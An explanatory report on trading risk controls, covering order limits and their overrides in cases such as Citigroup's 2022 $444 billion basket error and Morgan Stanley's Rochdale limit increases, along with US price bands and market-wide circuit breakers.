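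Raising the limit from 100,000 to 500,000 shares saves no genuine orders and lets through mistakes of 200,000 shares. Merrill's limits were far into the range where a higher limit only lets through more mistakes. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could have amounted to 63 days of trading. Some strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating, which suggests the business had never needed such high limits.

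Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of these limits, according to SEC Actions. They had a reason to set them high, since a rejected order annoys a customer immediately, while a serious error may not happen for years. In its periodic reviews, Merrill confirmed that the checks were working as designed but did not consider whether limits that high could stop anything.

Because errors are rare, tight limits are also hard to defend inside a firm. If one order in 10,000 has an extra zero, the 40,000-share limit rejects 200 genuine orders and has an even chance of catching the one mistake. Traders who see only the rejected genuine orders will ask for a higher limit.

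Those rates are invented, and the Merrill case offers only a count for comparison. Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq found that the firm had filed over 200 petitions about clearly erroneous trades between July 2011 and October 2014, or roughly five a month. They did not report how many orders Merrill sent in that time or how many good orders its checks rejected, so we can't use the count to calculate an error rate or to estimate how many more good orders stricter limits would have rejected.

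### Raising a limit during the day

A customer may have a good reason to trade more than usual. SEC staff allow a firm to raise a credit threshold that has blocked orders if the circumstances justify it and the firm follows its supervisory procedures and records its reasons. The Morgan Stanley case shows that a threshold gives little protection if it is raised for poor reasons.

On 25 October 2012, David Miller of the broker-dealer Rochdale Securities bought 1,625,000 Apple shares for almost $1 billion. A customer had supposedly asked for 1,625. Miller planned to share the profit with the customer if Apple's results that day raised the share price, and to call the purchase a mistake if they didn't. He bought about $525 million of the shares through Morgan Stanley, where Rochdale's limit was $200 million.

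Morgan Stanley raised the limit to $500 million at 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at 3:23 p.m. without a request from Rochdale. The account representative saw that the orders would exceed the limit, confirmed with Miller that they were intentional, and asked a supervisor sitting nearby for an increase.

One supervisor had to enter each increase and another had to confirm it, but the written procedures gave them no criteria for deciding. The recorded reason both times was "trading style", an option on a drop-down menu. One supervisor who confirmed the increases thought credit thresholds were mainly there to catch typing errors, and asking Miller was a reasonable way to check for those. But a credit threshold is supposed to keep a customer from running up losses it can't cover, and nobody considered whether Rochdale could afford the position.

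Apple's price fell, Rochdale lost about $5.3 million by the following day, and capital rules barred it from trading. It closed in about February 2013. Even the original $200 million limit looks too high for such a firm, because a fall of less than 3 percent on that much stock would have caused the same loss. The SEC found that Morgan Stanley had assigned Rochdale this limit in 2009 as part of a standard "starter bucket", again without written criteria. Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty.

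Firms also need to reverse temporary increases. In April 2012, Morgan Stanley raised Rochdale's limit from $200 million to $500 million and restored it the next day. If it had forgotten to restore the limit, Miller could have bought $500 million of Apple shares in October without anyone at Morgan Stanley approving an increase. FINRA recommends that firms have a process for returning limits to their original values and test any automatic function that does this.

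### What FINRA's examiners find

FINRA's examiners still find firms whose thresholds are unreasonable for their business, and others that can't produce documents to justify theirs. Without those documents, a later reviewer can't tell whether a firm chose a threshold deliberately or left it at a default. Examiners also find firms that change limits during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or that don't ensure temporary changes are reversed.

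Another finding is that some firms run several separate control systems and never add up the results. FINRA's example is one customer sending too many orders and cancellations across different connections and venues. A customer with four connections, each allowing 500 messages a second, can send 2,000 a second without setting off an alarm. As with credit, the remedy is either one shared limit or smaller limits that add up to an acceptable total.

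FINRA's *Market Access Rule* chapter from the previous year described all of these problems in much the same words. The repetition suggests that they persist, but FINRA does not say how many firms are involved, so readers cannot tell whether the problems are becoming rarer. The newer chapter adds market maker peg orders, whose prices follow the market automatically, to the order types that firms wrongly exempt from price checks. It also criticises firms that let an exchange set their financial thresholds, whereas the earlier chapter mentioned only alternative trading systems.

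NYSE Regulation's *Broker-Dealer Member Annual Compliance Memo* (2026) likewise reminds members that the exchange's risk controls only supplement their own.

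## Deciding which blocks a person may override

When an order exceeds a limit, a hard block rejects it, and the person or program that submitted it cannot override the rejection. A soft block shows a warning and holds the order until someone chooses to proceed. Firms often use both, with the soft block at a lower threshold, so that a large order triggers a warning and a much larger one is rejected.

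A soft block restores human review for unusual orders only. The trader may know that a client really is selling an entire holding, which a program can't detect by comparing numbers. Because a false alarm delays the trade by a few seconds instead of preventing it, the firm can set a much lower threshold.

In the earlier example of extra-zero mistakes, a hard block at 100,000 shares rejects no genuine orders but stops only a fifth of the mistakes. A soft block at 8,000 shares gives the trader a chance to catch all the others, but it also triggers a warning on one in five genuine orders. If one order in 10,000 is a mistake, the trader sees about 2,000 false alarms for each real mistake, and will probably dismiss the real warning out of habit.

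A hard block doesn't depend on anyone's attention or honesty. When Morgan Stanley asked David Miller of Rochdale whether his Apple orders were intentional, he said yes. A soft block would only have required the same confirmation from him. Soft blocks are also useless against a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, because nobody can answer the warnings in time. If the program answers them itself, the block doesn't stop any orders.

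### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders to sell $444 billion. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute.

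A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the bank's risk by selling shares. A tool that calculated how much of each company to sell was unavailable, so the trader picked a ready-made European index in the order entry system. The system accepts either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, and each unit was worth $7,684.40.

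The trader then looked at a field that normally shows the value of the basket (the whole set of orders). The system calculates it by multiplying the units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

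At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, 65 for hard blocks and the rest for soft blocks. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. One soft block, which applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, was designed to catch this mistake. It triggered, but it could not show the basket's value without a price feed, and its message was at the bottom of the list.

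The pop-up let the trader either cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. A second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. By 08:56:40 the orders were reaching Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, so the trader can't have spent more than about 40 seconds on the two pop-ups together.

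### Where the money stopped

The FCA traced the basket through each control:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket in the order entry system | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | −58 | −$248 billion |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused on arrival | −7 | −$7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | −242 | −$163 billion |
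| Available to execute until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Two hard blocks stopped the $248 billion in orders. One rejected any single order worth more than $2 billion, and the other any single order for more than 200 million shares. The FCA's announcement of the fine gives $255 billion because it includes seven orders, worth $7 billion in total, that the algorithmic trading system refused. Those seven failed because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, so $248 billion is the better measure of what the hard blocks stopped.

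The algorithm divided the other 284 orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. While it was selling, four more controls suspended 242 of those orders, some because messages were going out too fast and a few because a share price had moved by 15 percent. The subtraction leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The FCA doesn't explain the $1.4 billion difference, but it equals the value of the shares Citigroup sold.

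Those sales took place in 13 countries. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

According to the table, automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the basket, and the bank sold only 0.3 percent of it. But the $1.4 billion it sold was 24 times what the trader intended. The bank didn't sell more mainly because the algorithm was built to sell slowly, at roughly $100 million a minute, and the trader cancelled the orders after 14 minutes.

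The people monitoring for such errors missed this one. The desk that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders had handed over to another team at 08:48 because of planned leave. Within six seconds, the covering team's screen received 284 alerts, one for each order, all above $25 million. When the market fell, the team phoned trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, but did not connect the fall to its own bank. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

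### The hard block London lacked

The missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had never extended it to London. The block would have cancelled all 349 orders before any left the order entry system.

London's limit of $2 billion per order could not cap the total value of a basket. A basket of 349 orders, each just under the limit, could have reached nearly $698 billion without a single rejection. The limit blocked part of the actual basket only because some orders, such as those for the largest companies in the index, were far bigger than others. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days after the error, but that would still allow a basket of 349 orders to reach about $87 billion.

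The London desk also lacked a hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume. The bank applied that block to orders sent straight to an exchange but not to orders sent through its algorithms. According to both regulators, this block would also have stopped every order in the basket.

Citigroup added both blocks to the London system on 13 May. It set the basket limit at $4 billion, as in New York, which is 69 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell. A basket ten times the intended size would still pass, and only the soft block at $100 million would give anyone a chance to notice. A hard block loose enough to allow genuine business can prevent a disaster, but catching smaller errors still depends on somebody reading the warning.

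### What the fines were for

The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 for failing to act with due skill and care, failing to control its affairs responsibly, and lacking effective systems to keep erroneous orders out of the market. It based the fine on the revenue of the desks that had used the order entry system since May 2013, the month in which New York got its basket limit:

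£480.8 million × 15% for seriousness = £72.12 million

£72.12 million − 45% for mitigating factors, net of aggravating ones = £39.67 million

£39.67 million − 30% for settling early = £27.77 million

The starting figure therefore depended on how long London had gone without the block, not on the $1.4 billion of sales. The firm's later repairs and the PRA's separate penalty were mitigating factors, and its earlier fines were an aggravating factor.

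The PRA fined Citigroup £33,880,000 for weak trading controls between April 2018 and May 2022. It had repeatedly told the firm that these controls were poor, and the firm's own auditors had found similar faults. Citigroup had also tested its systems only separately. Following a test order through all of them might have revealed the gaps. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, describes the case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

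### One person as author and reviewer

The trader who wrote the order was the only person who reviewed it before it went out. The Bank of England describes the trader as experienced, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the mistake. The broken price feed largely excuses missing the first chance to catch the error, and the design of the pop-up partly excuses missing the second. Missing it at the final confirmation is harder to excuse, because the screen displayed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and neither regulator explains why the trader clicked OK.

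Habit is a plausible reason. In November 2020, another order from the same desk triggered a pop-up about price limits, and the trader closed it and carried on. The trader said afterwards that problems with market data often caused that pop-up. This time the warning was accurate, because a software update had wrongly attached price limits to the bank's own orders, though the loss was small. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

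The case is therefore good evidence against asking people to approve their own orders through a warning they see every day. It is weaker evidence against review by a second person, because the orders went ahead unless the monitoring teams intervened. A reviewer whose approval was required would at least have had to look at the basket. That would not have guaranteed a good decision, since two supervisors at Morgan Stanley approved each increase in Rochdale's limit.

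The case also cannot show how often soft blocks succeed. When a trader notices an extra zero and cancels the order, regulators have nothing to investigate, so enforcement cases are almost all failures. To measure how useful a warning is, a firm would need to count how often traders cancel after seeing it and how often they override it and regret doing so.

At 09:07 the same trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead they saw an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly. They went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30.

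The pop-ups prompted the trader to confirm an order they already believed was correct, whereas the risk system showed them a figure that contradicted what they had good reason to expect. A soft block is more likely to work if it makes the trader compare the order with what they expect. For example, it could require them to type the basket's total value in dollars, since retyping the 58 million would only repeat the error.

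### Who may release a blocked order

In the EU and the UK, the technical standard RTS 6 sets the detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. Article 15(6), which the UK publishes in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, covers orders that the firm's controls have blocked but that the firm "nevertheless wishes to submit". The firm must have a procedure for releasing these orders and may use it only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated individual must authorise it.

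RTS 6 is stricter than the arrangement at Morgan Stanley, where supervisors in the business approved limit increases that applied to every later order that day. Its exception covers one trade, and somebody outside the trading desk has to examine it. But Article 15 doesn't define exceptional circumstances or specify what risk managers should verify, so a firm could still reduce the procedure to collecting two signatures and selecting an option from a drop-down menu.

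The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A trader may override a soft block, ideally by doing something more than clicking, such as entering the order's details again. Several soft blocks in a row should also alert the staff who monitor trading. The briefing draws on a review of pre-trade controls that followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, which were among those Citigroup had sold into. It isn't binding, but national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

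ESMA does not allow traders to override hard blocks, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Risk management and compliance staff must take part in any change to it. ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can override it. By that test, Citigroup's problems extended beyond its order entry system. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, the bank's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the approval its policy required. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit.

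Article 15 allows a firm to release a single trade without changing the limit, whereas ESMA's guidance emphasises reviewing the limit itself. The safest reading of the two together is that a trader may never release an order stopped by a hard block, but the firm may, through the people named in its procedure.

Traders are also not allowed to split a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. ESMA expects firms to check both the original order and the running total of its pieces, which would expose the split. Splitting is legitimate when an exchange only caps the size of a single order, but it can still cause losses. In May 2018, Citigroup staff split a purchase that an exchange had rejected for exceeding its €20 million cap. Only the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time, and nobody noticed until later that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale.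 The unbalanced purchase pushed up the closing price and cost the bank $2.7 million.

If an algorithm determines an order's timing, price or quantity, ESMA classes the trading as algorithmic and these rules apply, even if a person approves each order. A parallel standard, RTS 7, requires exchanges to set their own limits, so an exchange can block an order that the firm has released. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* allows the exchange to authorise an order above its limits at a member's request, again temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

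RTS 6 remains in force in the EU, where ESMA's 2026 briefing applies it as current law. The UK kept the standard after leaving the EU, and Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* lists a version of the article dating from 31 December 2020 as in force. The FCA has proposed moving provisions of RTS 7 into its own handbook and revoking RTS 8. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* does not include RTS 6 among the standards it lists for change.

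The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) tested ten trading firms against RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many blocked any order that breached one before it could leave the firm's gateway. But some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls. At such a firm, a trader whose order is blocked may not know whom to ask for an override, and the person who answers may have no authority to decide.

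## Limiting prices and halting trading

An exchange can still prevent an order from trading after a broker-dealer releases it. US exchanges trade a stock only within a price band, a range around its recent price, and halt trading in the stock if its price gets stuck at the edge of the band. If the whole market falls far enough, they halt trading in every stock. Unlike a broker's checks, which apply to one firm's orders, a halt stops everyone, including traders whose orders have nothing wrong with them.

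### How the bands work

The exchanges and FINRA run the price bands under a joint plan, Limit Up-Limit Down, which they started in April 2013 in response to the flash crash of May 2010. The plan replaced the single-stock circuit breakers of June 2010, which halted a stock only after a bad trade had made its price jump, whereas the bands prevent the trade. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the plan's current text.

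Each band surrounds a reference price, the average price of trades in the stock over the previous five minutes. A trade of 100 shares counts as much as one of 10,000. Two data processors, which combine quotes and trades from all US venues, calculate this average continuously. They update the reference price only when the average has moved at least 1 percent from it, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds.

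The width of the band depends on the stock's tier and its closing price the day before:

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large US companies, and heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2. Leveraged funds get wider bands. For example, a fund that aims to move three times as much as its index has a 30 percent band if its price is above $3.

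A stock enters a limit state when the lowest offer to sell it on any exchange drops to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band. Trading can continue at that price. The limit state ends if traders fill or cancel all the orders waiting there within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause at every venue.

The 15-second wait separates brief gaps in supply or demand from larger moves. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, which administers the plan, lists 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so about 89 percent of limit states ended without a pause. Pauses averaged 43 a day among more than 10,000 securities. Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65 percent of the pauses, and 17 percent of all pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading.

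Pauses were 22 percent more frequent than in 2024. The committee still concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. It counted the pauses but did not examine whether pricing improved after them.

The listing exchange can also pause a stock when the best bid has fallen below the band while the best offer is still inside it. This condition occurred more than a million times in 2025. The committee considers most of these cases harmless, since they usually mean only that buyers and sellers are far apart.

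### A $50 stock falls through its band

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $50 at 11:00 a.m. Its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50.

If the price drifts down slowly, the band follows it. Once the five-minute average reaches $49.40, it has moved 1.2 percent, so the processor makes it the new reference price and the band becomes $46.93 to $51.87. A stock can lose much more than 5 percent in a day this way without a pause.

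In a sudden fall, the price reaches the edge of the band before the band can move. At 11:00:40, a large sell order uses up every bid down to $47.50, and 5,000 shares are still for sale at that price. The next bid is $47.20. The processor publishes this bid but marks it as non-executable because a trade at $47.20 would be outside the band. The stock is now in a limit state, and its reference price stays at $50.

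Nobody buys the 5,000 shares, so at 11:00:55 the listing exchange pauses trading. Traders can still send orders for the auction that will reopen the stock. The exchange collects these orders and looks for the price at which the most shares would trade.

| Auction price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48.00 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| $47.00 | 9,000 | 17,000 | 9,000 |
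| $46.50 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| $45.50 | 19,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

At 11:05:55 the stock reopens at $46.50. That becomes the new reference price, with a band from $44.18 to $48.83.

The auction has its own price limit, called a collar. According to the *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, which runs several exchanges, the first collar extends 5 percent beyond the band that caused the pause. In this example, the stock can reopen at a price as low as about $45.13. If the orders match only at a lower price, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the collar by the same amount again, to $42.75.

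The pause therefore doesn't keep the price above $47.50. In a severe fall, a stock could drop 5 percent to its lower band, reopen another 5 percent down and immediately start falling again. Four such rounds would take 21 minutes and cut the price by about a third. The plan allows this deliberately, because a company that has just announced terrible news should be worth less, but it slows the fall and gives buyers several chances to respond.

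### The open, the close and the night

Prices move most at the start and end of the day. Until February 2020, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading. They now start the day at their normal width, and the first reference price is usually the stock's opening price on its listing exchange.

Bands still double from 3:35 to 4:00 p.m. for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or less. If a pause is in effect during the last ten minutes of trading, the exchange holds the closing auction instead of reopening the stock, and the bands don't apply to that auction.

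A Merrill Lynch order sent Anadarko's shares from about $90 to one cent just before the close. Today's price band, which is doubled near the close, would have stopped ordinary trades below about $81, though some sellers could still have received a price bad enough for the exchanges to cancel the trade.

US exchanges began trading overnight on 6 December 2026, in a session that runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (Hürriyet Daily News, *US stock markets launch overnight trading*, 2026). Some private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8 percent of all trading between April and June. With so few orders waiting, a single mistake can move a price a long way.

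The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out simpler bands for these hours that stay fixed through the night. Each stock has two reference prices, its official close and its last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of these, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. A stock that closed at $50 and last traded at $54 as of 7:45 p.m. can trade between $40 and $64.80.

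Each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1. This keeps the range from becoming too narrow for cheap stocks, but it removes much of their protection. A $10 stock can fall 30 percent, and a $2 stock has no lower limit because its lower band would be below zero.

Trading doesn't pause when a stock's price reaches an overnight band, because the exchanges doubt that enough traders would be awake for a reopening auction. The listing exchange may halt a stock at its discretion, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night. The exchanges expect the bands to affect about one security a night. They plan to propose a second version in 2027, with bands that move and may be narrower.

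No price bands apply between 4:00 and 9:30 a.m. or between 4:00 and 8:00 p.m. Companies often publish results at these times, and the exchanges want prices to respond freely. Only a broker's check or one of the exchange's other controls can therefore stop a mistaken order at 5 a.m.

### Halting the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close, but not when it rises. If the index closed at 6,000, trading halts for 15 minutes at 5,580, a fall of 7 percent, and again at 5,220, a fall of 13 percent. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. At 4,800, a fall of 20 percent, trading ends for the day, whatever the time.

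The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from trading firms, describes how the trigger levels for trading halts changed. After the crash of October 1987, the exchanges set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, about 12 and 19 percent at the time. In January 1997 they raised them to 350 and 550 points. But share prices kept rising, so each trigger came to represent a smaller percentage fall.

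On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.54 percent in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found that the market had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

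The exchanges then switched to percentages and chose 10, 20 and 30 percent. The flash crash showed that 10 percent could be too high, and they adopted today's levels in 2012. The working group describes this history as a pendulum. The levels are based on a judgement about which past falls should have caused a halt, not on a formula. The EU and the UK have no market-wide circuit breaker, and each trading venue sets its own thresholds for halting individual securities.

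### What people do during a halt

The exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988 partly to give investors an "enhanced opportunity to assess information", a phrase quoted in IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*. During a halt, a trader can check whether the news justifies the price, cancel orders that no longer make sense and enter new ones for the reopening auction. An investor who thinks prices have fallen too far has time to find money and bid. Firms can also check whether their own software is causing the trouble.

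Exchange staff also help carry out halts. In March 2020 the NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before each halt and kept it open until every stock was trading again. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted the related futures by hand after hearing the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in that time.

Since October 2020, the futures have reopened after ten minutes, five minutes before stocks. Traders entering orders for the stock auctions can therefore use futures prices to judge what shares are worth.

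A halt restores the time for human review that automated trading removed, but nobody has to examine an order or approve the resumption. A five-minute halt may also be too short to find a mistake. Citigroup's trader took 14 minutes to find and cancel the mistaken basket.

### Halts that spread through funds

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after falls at home and abroad. The S&P 500 did not reach the 7 percent trigger, but the bands caused 1,278 pauses in individual securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products.

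Such a fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it owns, because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, the NYSE's own safeguards delayed the opening of many shares listed there. Traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth or trade the shares to protect themselves, so they had good reason to stop bidding. The funds' prices fell to their lower bands, which triggered the pauses. Traders then couldn't use a paused fund to offset the risk of holding another.

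Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying that some funds appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. An investor who sold at those prices lost more than the fall in the value of the fund's holdings.

Late openings can't explain all of the volatility. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq stock opened on schedule. And 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halt.

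The 327 affected products averaged more than three pauses each, which suggests that many reopened before enough buyers had returned. This happened even though the bands were twice their normal width for the first 15 minutes, as NYSE's *Volatility Mechanisms* sheet from that year shows. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed extending halts until buy and sell orders were closer to balance.

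In November 2017 the exchanges adopted the current reopening procedure, with its collars and extensions. Other venues must now usually wait for the listing exchange's auction, so that a stock doesn't resume trading at several different prices.

The market-wide halts on four days in March 2020 partly tested this approach. The NYSE and Cboe exchanges that list funds used collars with extensions when reopening after the halts, but Nasdaq did not yet do so. Exchange-traded products that reopened without these collars were more likely to hit a price band within 5 or 30 minutes. The exchanges list different funds, so the collars may not explain the whole difference.

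### The four halts of March 2020

The 7 percent trigger worked for the first time as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The working group gives these figures for the S&P 500, all measured from the previous close:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
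| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The circuit breakers mostly worked as intended. Exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities promptly, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the halts began. On 16 March the halt came one second after the open, when most of the index's stocks had not yet traded.

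It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed the market. The working group measured volatility as the second-to-second movement of the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Volatility was unusually high before the halts and subsided soon after trading resumed. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

But volatility is usually highest at the open, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of it, so prices would probably have settled somewhat even without a halt. The group compared the four days with January 2020 and with other turbulent days that spring, but it had no example of an equally large fall without a halt. Its members also ran the exchanges or traded on them.

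*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* has a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares the change around an event with the change in a comparison group. It finds that volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased immediately after markets reopened. Trading volume also rose, with more purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Research by the WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that returns stabilised on average and selling pressure eased.

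These results can all be true if a reopening is rough at first and buyers then arrive. The buying is the best evidence for the halts, because attracting buyers is one of their main purposes.

None of this shows that prices should have stopped falling. Much of the economy was about to close, and on all four days the index fell further after the halt. In an interview with MIT Sloan, the economist Hui Chen asked whether the market needed to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". A 7 percent fall triggers a halt whether investors are panicking or responding reasonably to terrible news.

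### The magnet effect

Chen's own research is about a drawback of halts that economists call the magnet effect. If investors expect trading to stop, some will hurry to trade first, and their orders push the price towards the trigger.

Trading halts are most dangerous for investors who have borrowed money. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of stock, bought with $2 million of its own money and an $8 million loan. After a fall of 7 percent, it has $1.3 million of its own money left. If the market then closes for the day and reopens 14 percent lower, the fund has lost everything. With trading open, it could have sold on the way down, so the prospect of a halt gives it a reason to sell early.

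Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled this behaviour mathematically and compared otherwise identical markets with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy stock from pessimistic ones. The optimists can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they have to sell those shares before it begins, and the pessimists will buy them only at a lower price.

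As the price nears a circuit breaker's trigger, volatility rises sharply, trading increases and large falls become more likely. The price reaches the trigger more often than it would reach the same level without the breaker. The breaker also lowers share prices generally.

The working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), adds that a halt can still benefit investors as a whole when it interrupts irrational speculation, but can harm them when it stops them from passing risk to someone better able to bear it. Regulators would need to know which kind of trading is more common, and nobody can tell that from the orders.

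In the best-known case, China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A fall of 5 percent halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day, and again on 7 January, when the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

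Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed prices from adjusting to information and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of stocks that were rising towards their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the index came within 3 percentage points of a market-wide trigger, so buyers seem to have hurried too.

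Still, Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the breaker, so it can't have been the only cause of the selling. China kept its daily price limits on individual stocks. In July 2026 it raised the limit for companies under a risk warning from 5 to 10 percent, as Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026) reports.

The WFE, however, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the US halts in March 2020, rather than rushing to trade as they would under a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine halts in six countries that month and found that in most of them, trading volume fell and the market became more stable as the halt approached.

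The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect for the 7 and 13 percent triggers, but on weaker grounds. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching 13. Two near misses can't rule out a magnet effect, because the effect makes a halt more likely but not certain. Three of the four halts also came so soon after the open that investors had little time to rush to trade before them.

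The breakers' design probably explains much of the disagreement. China's second trigger was only 2 percentage points beyond its first and shut investors out until the next day, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do so at once. The US market was in a similar position in October 1997, and exchanges later suspected that having the two triggers so close together had added to the selling. In March 2020, the next US trigger was 6 percentage points further away and would have halted trading for only another 15 minutes. Nobody has tested whether selling speeds up as the US market nears its 20 percent trigger, which would close the market for the day.

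In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited China's experience when it recommended that the first US trigger return to about 10 percent. One of its members later joined the working group and, after reviewing the data from March 2020, agreed that the trigger could stay at 7 percent.

### Calming prices and containing errors

The case for bands and halts looks different if they are meant to contain mistakes. A price band limits how far from recent prices a mistaken order can execute. At Cboe, for example, a market order to sell executes only down to the lower band, and the exchange cancels or reprices the rest. The band works whether or not investors calm down or anyone notices the error. It would have prevented the one-cent trades of the flash crash, whatever their cause.

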